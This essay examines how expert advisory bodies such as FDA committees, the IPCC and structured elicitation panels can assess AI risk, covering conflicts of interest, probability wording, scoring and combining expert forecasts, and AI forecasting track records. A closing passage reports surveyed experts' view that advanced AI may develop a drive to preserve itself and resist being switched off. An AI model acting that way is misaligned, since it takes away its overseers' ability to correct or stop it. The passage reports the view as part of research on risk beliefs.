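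Members with conflicts of interest do not always change a committee's decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* describes a 2006 study which found that 28% of committee members disclosed conflicts and only 1% recused themselves. Excluding the conflicted members would not have reversed the outcome of any meeting, but Peter Lurie, the study's lead author, replied that nobody would accept that argument about a jury. In a later review of three cancer drugs, members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted to keep the drugs' approvals more than three-quarters of the time, and the other members did so two-thirds of the time. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reports that one of the six outcomes would have been different without the members who had waivers.

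The FDA examines the interests of the scientists on its advisory committees more carefully than those of the patient and consumer representatives. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group took money from the sponsor itself. The FDA can authorise such members to take part under a type of waiver that it has never published. The study did not test whether these members voted differently.

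Opening the meetings to the public has a similar weakness. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes a study of 161 meetings, where most members of the public who spoke wanted the FDA to approve the drug, especially those who had taken it or reported a conflict of interest. People who might be harmed by a drug later have less reason to attend. An open hearing on an AI model could likewise attract mostly the model's customers.

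### How the IPCC reaches agreement

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the member governments chooses the authors for their expertise and for a spread of regions and views. For its sixth assessment, the panel picked 721 people from more than 2,800 nominees.

The authors send a first draft to other experts and a second draft to experts and governments, and they must respond to every comment. The sixth assessment's volume on physical science received about 78,000 comments. Review editors then check that the authors have dealt with them. Finally, government delegates go through a short summary for policymakers line by line and approve it only when none of them objects. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the much longer full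 report without line-by-line editing.

This system let through a serious mistake in 2007, when an IPCC report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from a campaign group's report, not from peer-reviewed research, and reviewers had questioned it. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the panel's procedures. It found them successful overall but wanted review editors to use their authority more firmly. It also criticised authors who had expressed high confidence in vague statements with little evidence, and it noted that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy. The panel adopted one in 2011, and candidates must now disclose their interests before appointment. Nobody has measured the policy's effect as Pham-Kanter did for drug committees, and doing so would be hard because IPCC authors don't cast votes.

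Katharine Mach and colleagues measured the effect of government approval in a 2016 study that compared successive drafts of summaries. Summaries generally grew during government review, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. In the one summary they tracked through every stage, the authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, mainly to make the text clearer and more rigorous. But summaries shrank when governments could not agree. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead a chapter on international cooperation, said that delegates cut almost three-quarters of his section of the summary in 2014. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

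### Words for probabilities

IPCC authors have to use specific words for specific ranges of probability. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how much good evidence there is and how consistent it is. In principle, this prevents ministers from interpreting a phrase however suits them, as they could with the Southwood working party's "most unlikely".

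The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. In their first study, in 2009, readers' answers were often far from the official meanings, even when those meanings were in front of them. Answers also varied with what people already believed about climate change. A larger study in 2014, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, found that readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely".

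Printing the numbers next to the words, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought readers' answers closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart across the countries and languages in the study. Putting the definitions in a footnote or an annex is not enough. The readers were members of the public, and ministers' officials might interpret the words alone more accurately. Even so, few other rules for advisory bodies have as much evidence behind them, and printing the numbers costs almost nothing.

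### Whether consensus makes a panel too cautious

A text that hundreds of authors and every government must accept could understate the danger. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and they fear looking alarmist.

The best evidence comes from sea-level projections. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in 2012 that the sea had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0. In 2007 the panel projected a further rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow into the sea, because the panel thought the published research gave no sound basis for a number. The panel explained this in the text, but a reader who remembered only the range would have missed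 the part that could turn out worst.

Temperature projections have been closer. Rahmstorf's group found that warming had matched the IPCC's estimates well. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007, including some of the IPCC's. They found 10 consistent with what happened, or 14 after allowing for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. The glacier claim overstated the danger. The panel seems to have been too cautious about some subjects but not others. These comparisons can't show whether its procedures were responsible, because a scientist working alone might also leave out what she could not model.

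Like the sea-level authors, an AI panel will often face a possible danger that nobody knows how to quantify. It could describe that danger beside the headline range, perhaps with the members' individual estimates, instead of leaving it out until everyone agrees on a number.

### What strict rules cost

People who favour looser rules say that strict ones drive away the best advisers, and there is some evidence for this. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that after Congress passed a law that effectively kept people with conflicts off FDA drug committees, members' average expertise dropped sharply and the committees became more inclined to vote for approval. Expertise predicted votes better than financial ties did. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely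 to under a broader one.

The study compares votes before and after the law, so other changes, such as better drugs, may explain part of the increase. The study is still a good reason not to ban every expert who has ever taken a company's money, and together with Pham-Kanter's results it supports judging experts by the kind of tie they have to a company. A committee reviewing an OpenAI model could exclude people who own OpenAI shares or sit on one of its advisory boards, but keep a professor who has done paid research for several laboratories.

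Another drawback of these rules is delay. IPCC assessments take six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which is why the UN's new AI panel is to report every year. The American rules are faster but could still be too slow for AI. The 15 days' notice required for a committee meeting would use up at least half of the government's early access to a new model under Executive Order 14409. The president can waive the notice period for national security or in exceptional circumstances.

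Rules can also push advice into private conversations. Sean Tunis, a former official at Medicare, the US health programme for older people, said that experts would criticise the evidence for a treatment in private but almost none would do so at a microphone. AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* reports that his committee eventually replaced yes-or-no votes with ratings. That suggests letting members argue in private but publishing the committee's reasons and individual scores, though nobody seems to have tested whether this works better.

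An agency can also avoid the rules by not calling a meeting. Joseph Daval, a lawyer who studied the FDA's committees, found that they reviewed about half of new drugs in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. Nobody has established why. The Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) reports that the FDA's action matched the committee's recommendation in 262 of 298 cases. Much of that agreement may come from the agency and its advisers reading the same evidence. The agency turned down 67% of the drugs that received a negative vote, so it overrode its advisers' objections about a third of the time.

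### How Nixon ended his science committee

President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its members, mostly university and industry scientists, advised in confidence. No statute protected the committee.

In 1969 Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, led a White House review of a supersonic airliner that the government was helping to pay for. The review recommended ending the support, and the White House kept it secret. Garwin then testified against the aircraft in Congress, which stopped the funding in 1971. Other scientists linked to the committee had publicly opposed Nixon's missile defence system. In January 1973, at the start of his second term, Nixon accepted the members' resignations and did not replace them. He also abolished the White House science office and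 gave the job of science adviser to the head of the National Science Foundation, who did it while still running the foundation.

Nixon was also cutting the White House staff, so the quarrels may not have been his only reason. He had a fair complaint, because a president can hardly speak freely to advisers who may campaign against him. But Garwin did not disclose the secret report, which became public only after a lawsuit. If he had kept quiet, Congress would have voted without hearing from one of the people who knew the subject best.

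Congress re-established the White House science office by law in 1976. The committee got a lasting successor only in 1990, through an executive order, and later presidents have been free to replace or ignore it. The reactor committee is better protected because an executive order cannot abolish a committee that Congress created. President Trump's 2025 order could still take away most of the work the commission had added by regulation.

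## Scoring experts and combining their probabilities

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting experts' probabilities, often scoring the experts, and combining their answers. A committee's vote doesn't show how sure each member is, or whether the surest members have been right before. Engineers have used versions of the procedure since the 1970s, and researchers have recently begun applying it to frontier AI.

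### The Brier score

Suppose two experts forecast whether criminals will use a new model in a major cyberattack within a year. One says 90%, the other says 60%, and no attack happens. On the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the first expert gets 0.9² = 0.81 and the second a better 0.6² = 0.36. If the attack had happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. (The Good Judgment Project also added the squared gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score.)

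Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives experts a reason to report what they believe. If an expert believes the chance is p but reports q, her expected score, where lower is better, is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Her report affects only the second term, which is zero only when q = p. An expert who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 if she says so and 0.33 if she says 90%. If the gap were not squared, she would expect 0.48 from saying 60% and 0.40 from saying 100%, so she would do best by pretending to be certain. Even with squaring, an expert who mainly wants to come first in a large field may still exaggerate, because a bold forecast that turns out right beats a sensible one.

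Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, object to adding up Brier scores over many questions. An expert who says 50% for every toss of an unfamiliar coin gets the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, though her probabilities matched the results only in the second case. Measuring calibration separately, as Tetlock did with his political experts, avoids this problem.

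### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the classical model in the 1980s to decide how much weight to give each expert. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis, which the data can count against.

Experts first answer a set of test questions, often about ten, from their own field. They don't know the answers, but the organisers know them or will learn them later. For each question, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

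The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss those shares by at least as much. The mismatch is 2N times the sum of s ln(s/p) over the four sections, where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values in a section and p is the share expected there. Analysts convert the mismatch to a probability using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

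The information score rewards narrow ranges. It measures how far an expert's probabilities are from being spread evenly over the whole plausible scale. An expert whose 90% range covers the middle half of the scale scores about 0.4, and one whose range covers only the middle tenth scores about 1.8.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and analysts choose the cut-off that makes the combined answer score best on the test questions. With the cut-off, an expert can't expect to gain weight in the long run by misstating her beliefs.

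Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each estimate the chance that releasing a model leads to a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion within a year. Each also answered ten test questions with 90% ranges. The ranges covered a fifth of the scale for Ana, a tenth for Ben and a twentieth for Cleo. The cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | True values in the four sections | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Chance of the attack |
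|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.78 | 59% | 4% |
| Ben | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.76 | 0.55 | 41% | 10% |
| Cleo | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.38 | 0.0043 | 0 | 40% |

Equal weights give 18%, while the performance weights give 0.59 × 4% + 0.41 × 10%, or about 6.5%. A minister who would block any release with more than a 10% chance of such an attack would block this one under equal weights and allow it under performance weights. Performance weights can also raise the estimate. If Cleo had said 0.1%, ignoring her would have moved it from 4.7% to 6.5%.

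The difference between Ana's and Ben's weights means little, because a perfectly calibrated expert is roughly as likely to score near 0.31 as near 0.68. Cleo's result is much harder to put down to luck, since a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 550 attempts, though she could still be right about the attack. Dropping her and averaging the other two would have given 7%, so nearly all of the change comes from the cut-off.

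### Whether the weights beat a plain average

Experts like Cleo are common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Government departments and other organisations commissioned these studies between 2006 and 2015, and each panel had 4 to 21 people.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when scored on the same test questions that had set the weights. That comparison favors performance weights, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights then won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about one in 1,000.

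The combined score was typically about 1.4 times as high with performance weights as with a plain average, down from 3.4 times on the original questions. The whole advantage came from narrower ranges, which made the weighted answers about twice as informative. Their calibration scores, however, were only about three-quarters as high as those of the plain average. A company planning its security budget might welcome the narrower ranges despite the lower calibration, while a minister worried about a rare disaster might reasonably prefer the wider and better-calibrated answer.

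Critics have found that equal weights do nearly as well as performance weights. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he checked, which could easily be luck. Using a similar method, Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant one when they expanded the set to 40.

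Cooke replies that leaving out one question is biased against his method, because it raises the weight of whoever did badly on that question. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If an analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and their combined probability for the missing tail falls from 50% to 32%.

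Cooke is defending a method he invented, but his arithmetic is right. A separate analysis of 62 earlier studies, led by Justin Eggstaff, also favoured performance weights. The evidence supports a modest advantage for performance weights when there are enough good test questions. It doesn't show that equal weights are a serious mistake. In one of the 33 studies, about San Diego, equal weights did better no matter how many questions were used to set the performance weights.

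Performance weights can also be awkward to defend in public. In 12 of the 33 studies, the most commonly used version of the method gave the same answer as the single best expert, so the other experts on those panels might question why they were consulted.

### Delphi and IDEA

Weighting experts' answers can't correct for differences in how they understood the question. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous member to sway the rest. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than ordinary meetings or a plain average of first answers, though many of the experiments used students.

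The largest recent example in AI is a three-round study from late 2025, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The 272 participants put the average chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5%, if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not how precisely anyone knows the risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise belief rather than calibrated frequencies. A catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so two experts who gave the same number may have had very different events in mind.

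The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi designed to catch such misunderstandings. Each expert first investigates the question alone and writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The group then discusses the answers with a facilitator to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, without having to agree. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 test by Hanea and colleagues in which the procedure improved accuracy. The protocol also addresses the earlier worry about copying, because experts write down their first estimates before hearing anyone else's.

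### Averages, odds and pushing towards the extremes

The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of weights. Suppose one expert gives 2027 to 2029 as her 90% range for some AI capability, and another gives 2041 to 2051. Averaging the start dates and the end dates produces 2034 to 2040, a period both experts think unlikely. Averaging the probabilities for each year keeps most of the probability in the experts' original ranges. According to Colson and Cooke, ranges produced by averaging the endpoints failed a standard calibration test in 18 of the 33 studies.

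Another rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. Ana's 4% is odds of 1 to 24, Ben's 10% is 1 to 9 and Cleo's 40% is 2 to 3. Multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root gives about 0.146 to 1, or 13%, compared with 18% for the plain average. This rule gives less influence to one high answer among several low ones, but a single expert who says 0% forces the result to zero, whatever the others know.

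Analysts sometimes push the pooled forecast further towards 0% or 100%, as the Good Judgment Project did. This makes sense when experts hold different evidence. If a question starts at even odds and three experts each reach 70% from separate evidence, the pooled forecast should be about 93%. If all three relied on the same report, it should stay at 70%. When the evidence partly overlaps, the forecast should fall between the two.

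The starting rate matters when combining forecasts of rare harms. Suppose similar models have caused a certain harm 1% of the time, and three experts with separate evidence each say 4%. Each has roughly quadrupled the odds, so together they justify about 41%. A formula that only pushes forecasts away from 50% would instead lower the 4%, for example to less than 0.2% if it squares the odds. An AI panel should therefore avoid this adjustment unless it knows both the starting rate and how much evidence its members share. Members who have all read the developer's test results probably share most of their evidence.

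### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

In a 2025 pilot, Murray and colleagues studied what a model's score on the hacking test Cybench implies about real attacks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles, which researchers can rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. The pilot used five, ranging from one that took 7 minutes to one that took five and a half hours. For each puzzle, experts imagined a language model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware to attack a large company. The organisers told them that the chance was 25% without AI.

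Experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise it. Seven people answered every question, but on the hardest puzzle the organisers excluded the answers of two participants who had misread it. Three experts in one group finished that puzzle at 70%, 70% and 75%, and two in the other group both finished at 38%. The average of the five estimates is 58%, although no expert's final estimate was between 38% and 70%.

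The groups differed over what the puzzles measure. The first thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a lot. The second thought that each puzzle isolates one problem, whereas real malware has to handle many at once. Discussion seems to have moved people towards their own group's view. On the second-hardest puzzle, one member of the first group went from 40% to 55% after hearing colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. A minister who heard from only one group would have seen far more agreement than there was across both.

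A larger project followed in December, when Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to estimate the figures for one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller companies. Forecasters with strong records led the discussion between the two rounds of estimates, and every expert's answers counted equally.

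The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. An expert whose estimate is far from the others should usually give a wider range, but some barely widened theirs. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The disagreement has become more pressing because, they report, leading models went from solving about a fifth of Cybench to more than half during 2025, which brought the harder puzzles within reach.

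Recruiting nine people for dozens of estimates each takes weeks or months, so the project used a language model to simulate five invented experts for the other scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. However, their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did.

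The language models' agreement deserves little trust. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares answers to the same question from many models and 1,321 AI researchers, and finds that the researchers' answers varied five times as much. Asking a language model how dangerous language models are is also somewhat circular, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

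Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts. It describes expert elicitation as partly a way to make up for tests that don't resemble real attacks closely enough. It also criticises the common assumption that the steps of an attack are independent, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Allowing for such links is hard because a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be linked. Any set of scenarios leaves some out, so the totals are often best read as lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models on different assumptions. If one safeguard ranks above another in all of them, a minister can use that ranking even when the models' estimates of total damage differ widely.

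### Test questions for events that have never happened

Cooke's method scores experts on questions with known answers, but there is no list of past AI catastrophes from which to draw such questions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident records, while biosecurity experts mostly have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. The paper therefore recommends training biosecurity experts in calibration, which modestly improved forecasters' accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

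Cooke's answer is to test experts on related questions. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* (Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues, 2014) studied whether two invasive fish would establish themselves in Lake Erie. It tested 11 experts on 15 other questions from their field, and the weighted answers were better calibrated and more informative than the plain average. A panel of AI experts could similarly predict how many tasks the next model will complete, how many novices in an unpublished trial will finish a laboratory procedure with a model's help, or how long hospitals will take to patch a newly announced flaw.

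These questions would expose an expert like Cleo, whose ranges are far too narrow even on familiar subjects. They are weaker evidence about who is right about catastrophes. Colson and Cooke's comparisons use some test questions to predict performance on others, because researchers rarely get to observe the events experts were hired to judge. So even the best evidence for the method doesn't directly show that it improves answers about unprecedented events.

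Another approach is to check parts of the estimate. In an uplift study, researchers give novices access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a task. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing such results with what experts had predicted for the same step. This comparison can't show whether the model of the whole attack leaves something out. Small errors also compound. If experts overstate the probability of each of ten steps by a tenth, the overall estimate will be 2.6 times too high.

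Organisers can also plant mistakes to see whether reviewers are paying attention. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes sending a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which the researchers had falsified along with the reasons for them. He rejected all three. The test involved only one expert, and the probabilities concerned attacks without AI, where there is experience to draw on. Still, the check takes little effort, and few advisory committees do anything like it.

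In the cybersecurity pilot, more discussion might not have settled whether 38% or 70% was more accurate. A trial would test the two groups' explanations by having people with ordinary criminals' skills try to build working malware, some with a capable model and some without.

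## What AI experts predict, and how they have done

Most forecasts about AI come from surveys and standing panels whose members have never had to answer test questions like Cooke's. Many of their predictions about AI capabilities can now be checked, and on the whole the experts underestimated progress. Hardly any of their predictions about catastrophe can be checked yet.

### The survey of 2023 and the tournament of 2022

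In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before.

The answers depended heavily on wording. Some of the researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every job by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for tasks. A machine that outperforms people at every task should also be able to do every job, so the gap is better evidence of how people answer surveys than of how AI will develop.

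Answers about extinction had the same problem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey's preprint, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other researchers were asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control the AI. Their median was 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Some researchers also gave very high figures, which raised the average answer to the broader question to about 16%, three times the median.

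In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. At the end, the median AI specialist still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

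### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. The institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, had run the tournament. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI progress that took place:

| What AI achieved | Chance given by specialists | Chance given by superforecasters |
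|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four surprises all depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are closer to one surprise. Any one of them favours the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters', with odds of only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the four were separate, the combined odds would be about 65 to 1.

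The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the specialists by more. The specialists expected faster progress in both fields, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although each group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's.

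People have not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on a forecasting website. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

Since 2025 the institute has also run monthly surveys of more than 330 computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside 60 superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier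 than predicted. The score is a rough measure because it is based on only 15 problems, of which the model solved five.

In spring 2026 the experts again underestimated the pace of AI progress. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical than the experts in 2022, now expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts did.

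### A proof that may not count

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The median expert's answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics. The Lean community blog certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check that found no errors.

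The forecasters who gave a 10% chance by 2027 will probably still score well, because the question depends on recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after a solution is published. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, gave only a 2% chance for 2027 for this reason, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that Clay's recognition is still pending. A minister who looked only at the scores could conclude that the panel had judged AI's mathematical ability well.

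The forecasters' written reasons are more informative here than their probabilities. One specialist wrongly thought that current AI could not do such creative mathematics "at all", and others wrongly thought it would take entirely new kinds of model. Other forecasters gave low probabilities because of Clay's waiting period, which was a sound reason. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's figure, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said his company was close to solving one of the problems.

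Company leaders, by contrast, have often expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, and four of the five it has settled either gave too early a date or failed. One of the four was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website collects the most attention-grabbing claims, so it probably makes leaders look worse than a random sample would. A minister has good reason to expect faster progress than the panel's median forecast, but not to adopt a chief executive's dates.

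### From capability to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe combines judgements about what AI will be able to do and how much harm would follow. The forecasts whose dates have passed test only the first. An adviser could correctly predict every benchmark score for ten years and still be wrong about whether criminals would use the models, whether defenders would keep up, or whether a model would resist human control.

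The panel's answers give an idea of how much the risk depends on AI's capabilities. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 5%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median was 2% if AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI could by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

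If the medians reflect how an individual thinks, an expert who moved from the panel's overall view to certainty about rapid progress would roughly double her estimate of the danger. Among people who all expect rapid progress, estimates differ by much more than twofold.

In the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. This result is based on 38 questions, only some of them about AI, so a modest correlation could still appear when more questions resolve in 2030.

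The record suggests that experts have underestimated progress, so their estimates of danger are probably too low as well if they were right about how much harm a given capability would do. But their estimates of harm remain largely untested, and they could have overestimated harm while underestimating progress. A minister could fairly raise the panel's estimates on the evidence about progress, perhaps by up to a factor of two, but that evidence doesn't justify raising 5% to 50%.

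AI forecasters have the same gap in their record. The institute reports that a model matched superforecasters on its general forecasting test in July 2026. Four leading models now forecast a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the human experts' 2%. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well the models' forecasting skill extends to less ordinary questions.

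### How much harm by 2030

In a three-round survey, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to weapons. If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, it stayed above 10% for five, including cyberattacks and weapons, unemployment and inequality, and environmental harm.

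These figures are much higher than the LEAP panel's, partly because they cover different events. Saeri and colleagues counted both $100 billion in losses and intangible damage, such as the collapse of democratic norms, as catastrophes. Their figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise, while LEAP reports medians.

The forecasts differ even when the events are more similar. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and a one in four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies about 16% by 2031. The panel in the other study gave 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, although its threshold for deaths was a million, not 50. At least one of these groups must be poorly calibrated, unless the intangible harms and the assumption of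 no new safeguards explain the gap.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, says that under most risk frameworks a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and require action. But Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a convenient level for comparing risks, and they warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below it. A minister can use the study to see what worries these experts most, but it is weak support for a legal duty that applies once a risk reaches 10%.

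### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI specialists whose beliefs fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own and that people can simply switch off a system that behaves badly. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself, and so might resist being switched off.

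The answers also differed by job. Asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, which means many people who think the risks are overstated still take them seriously.

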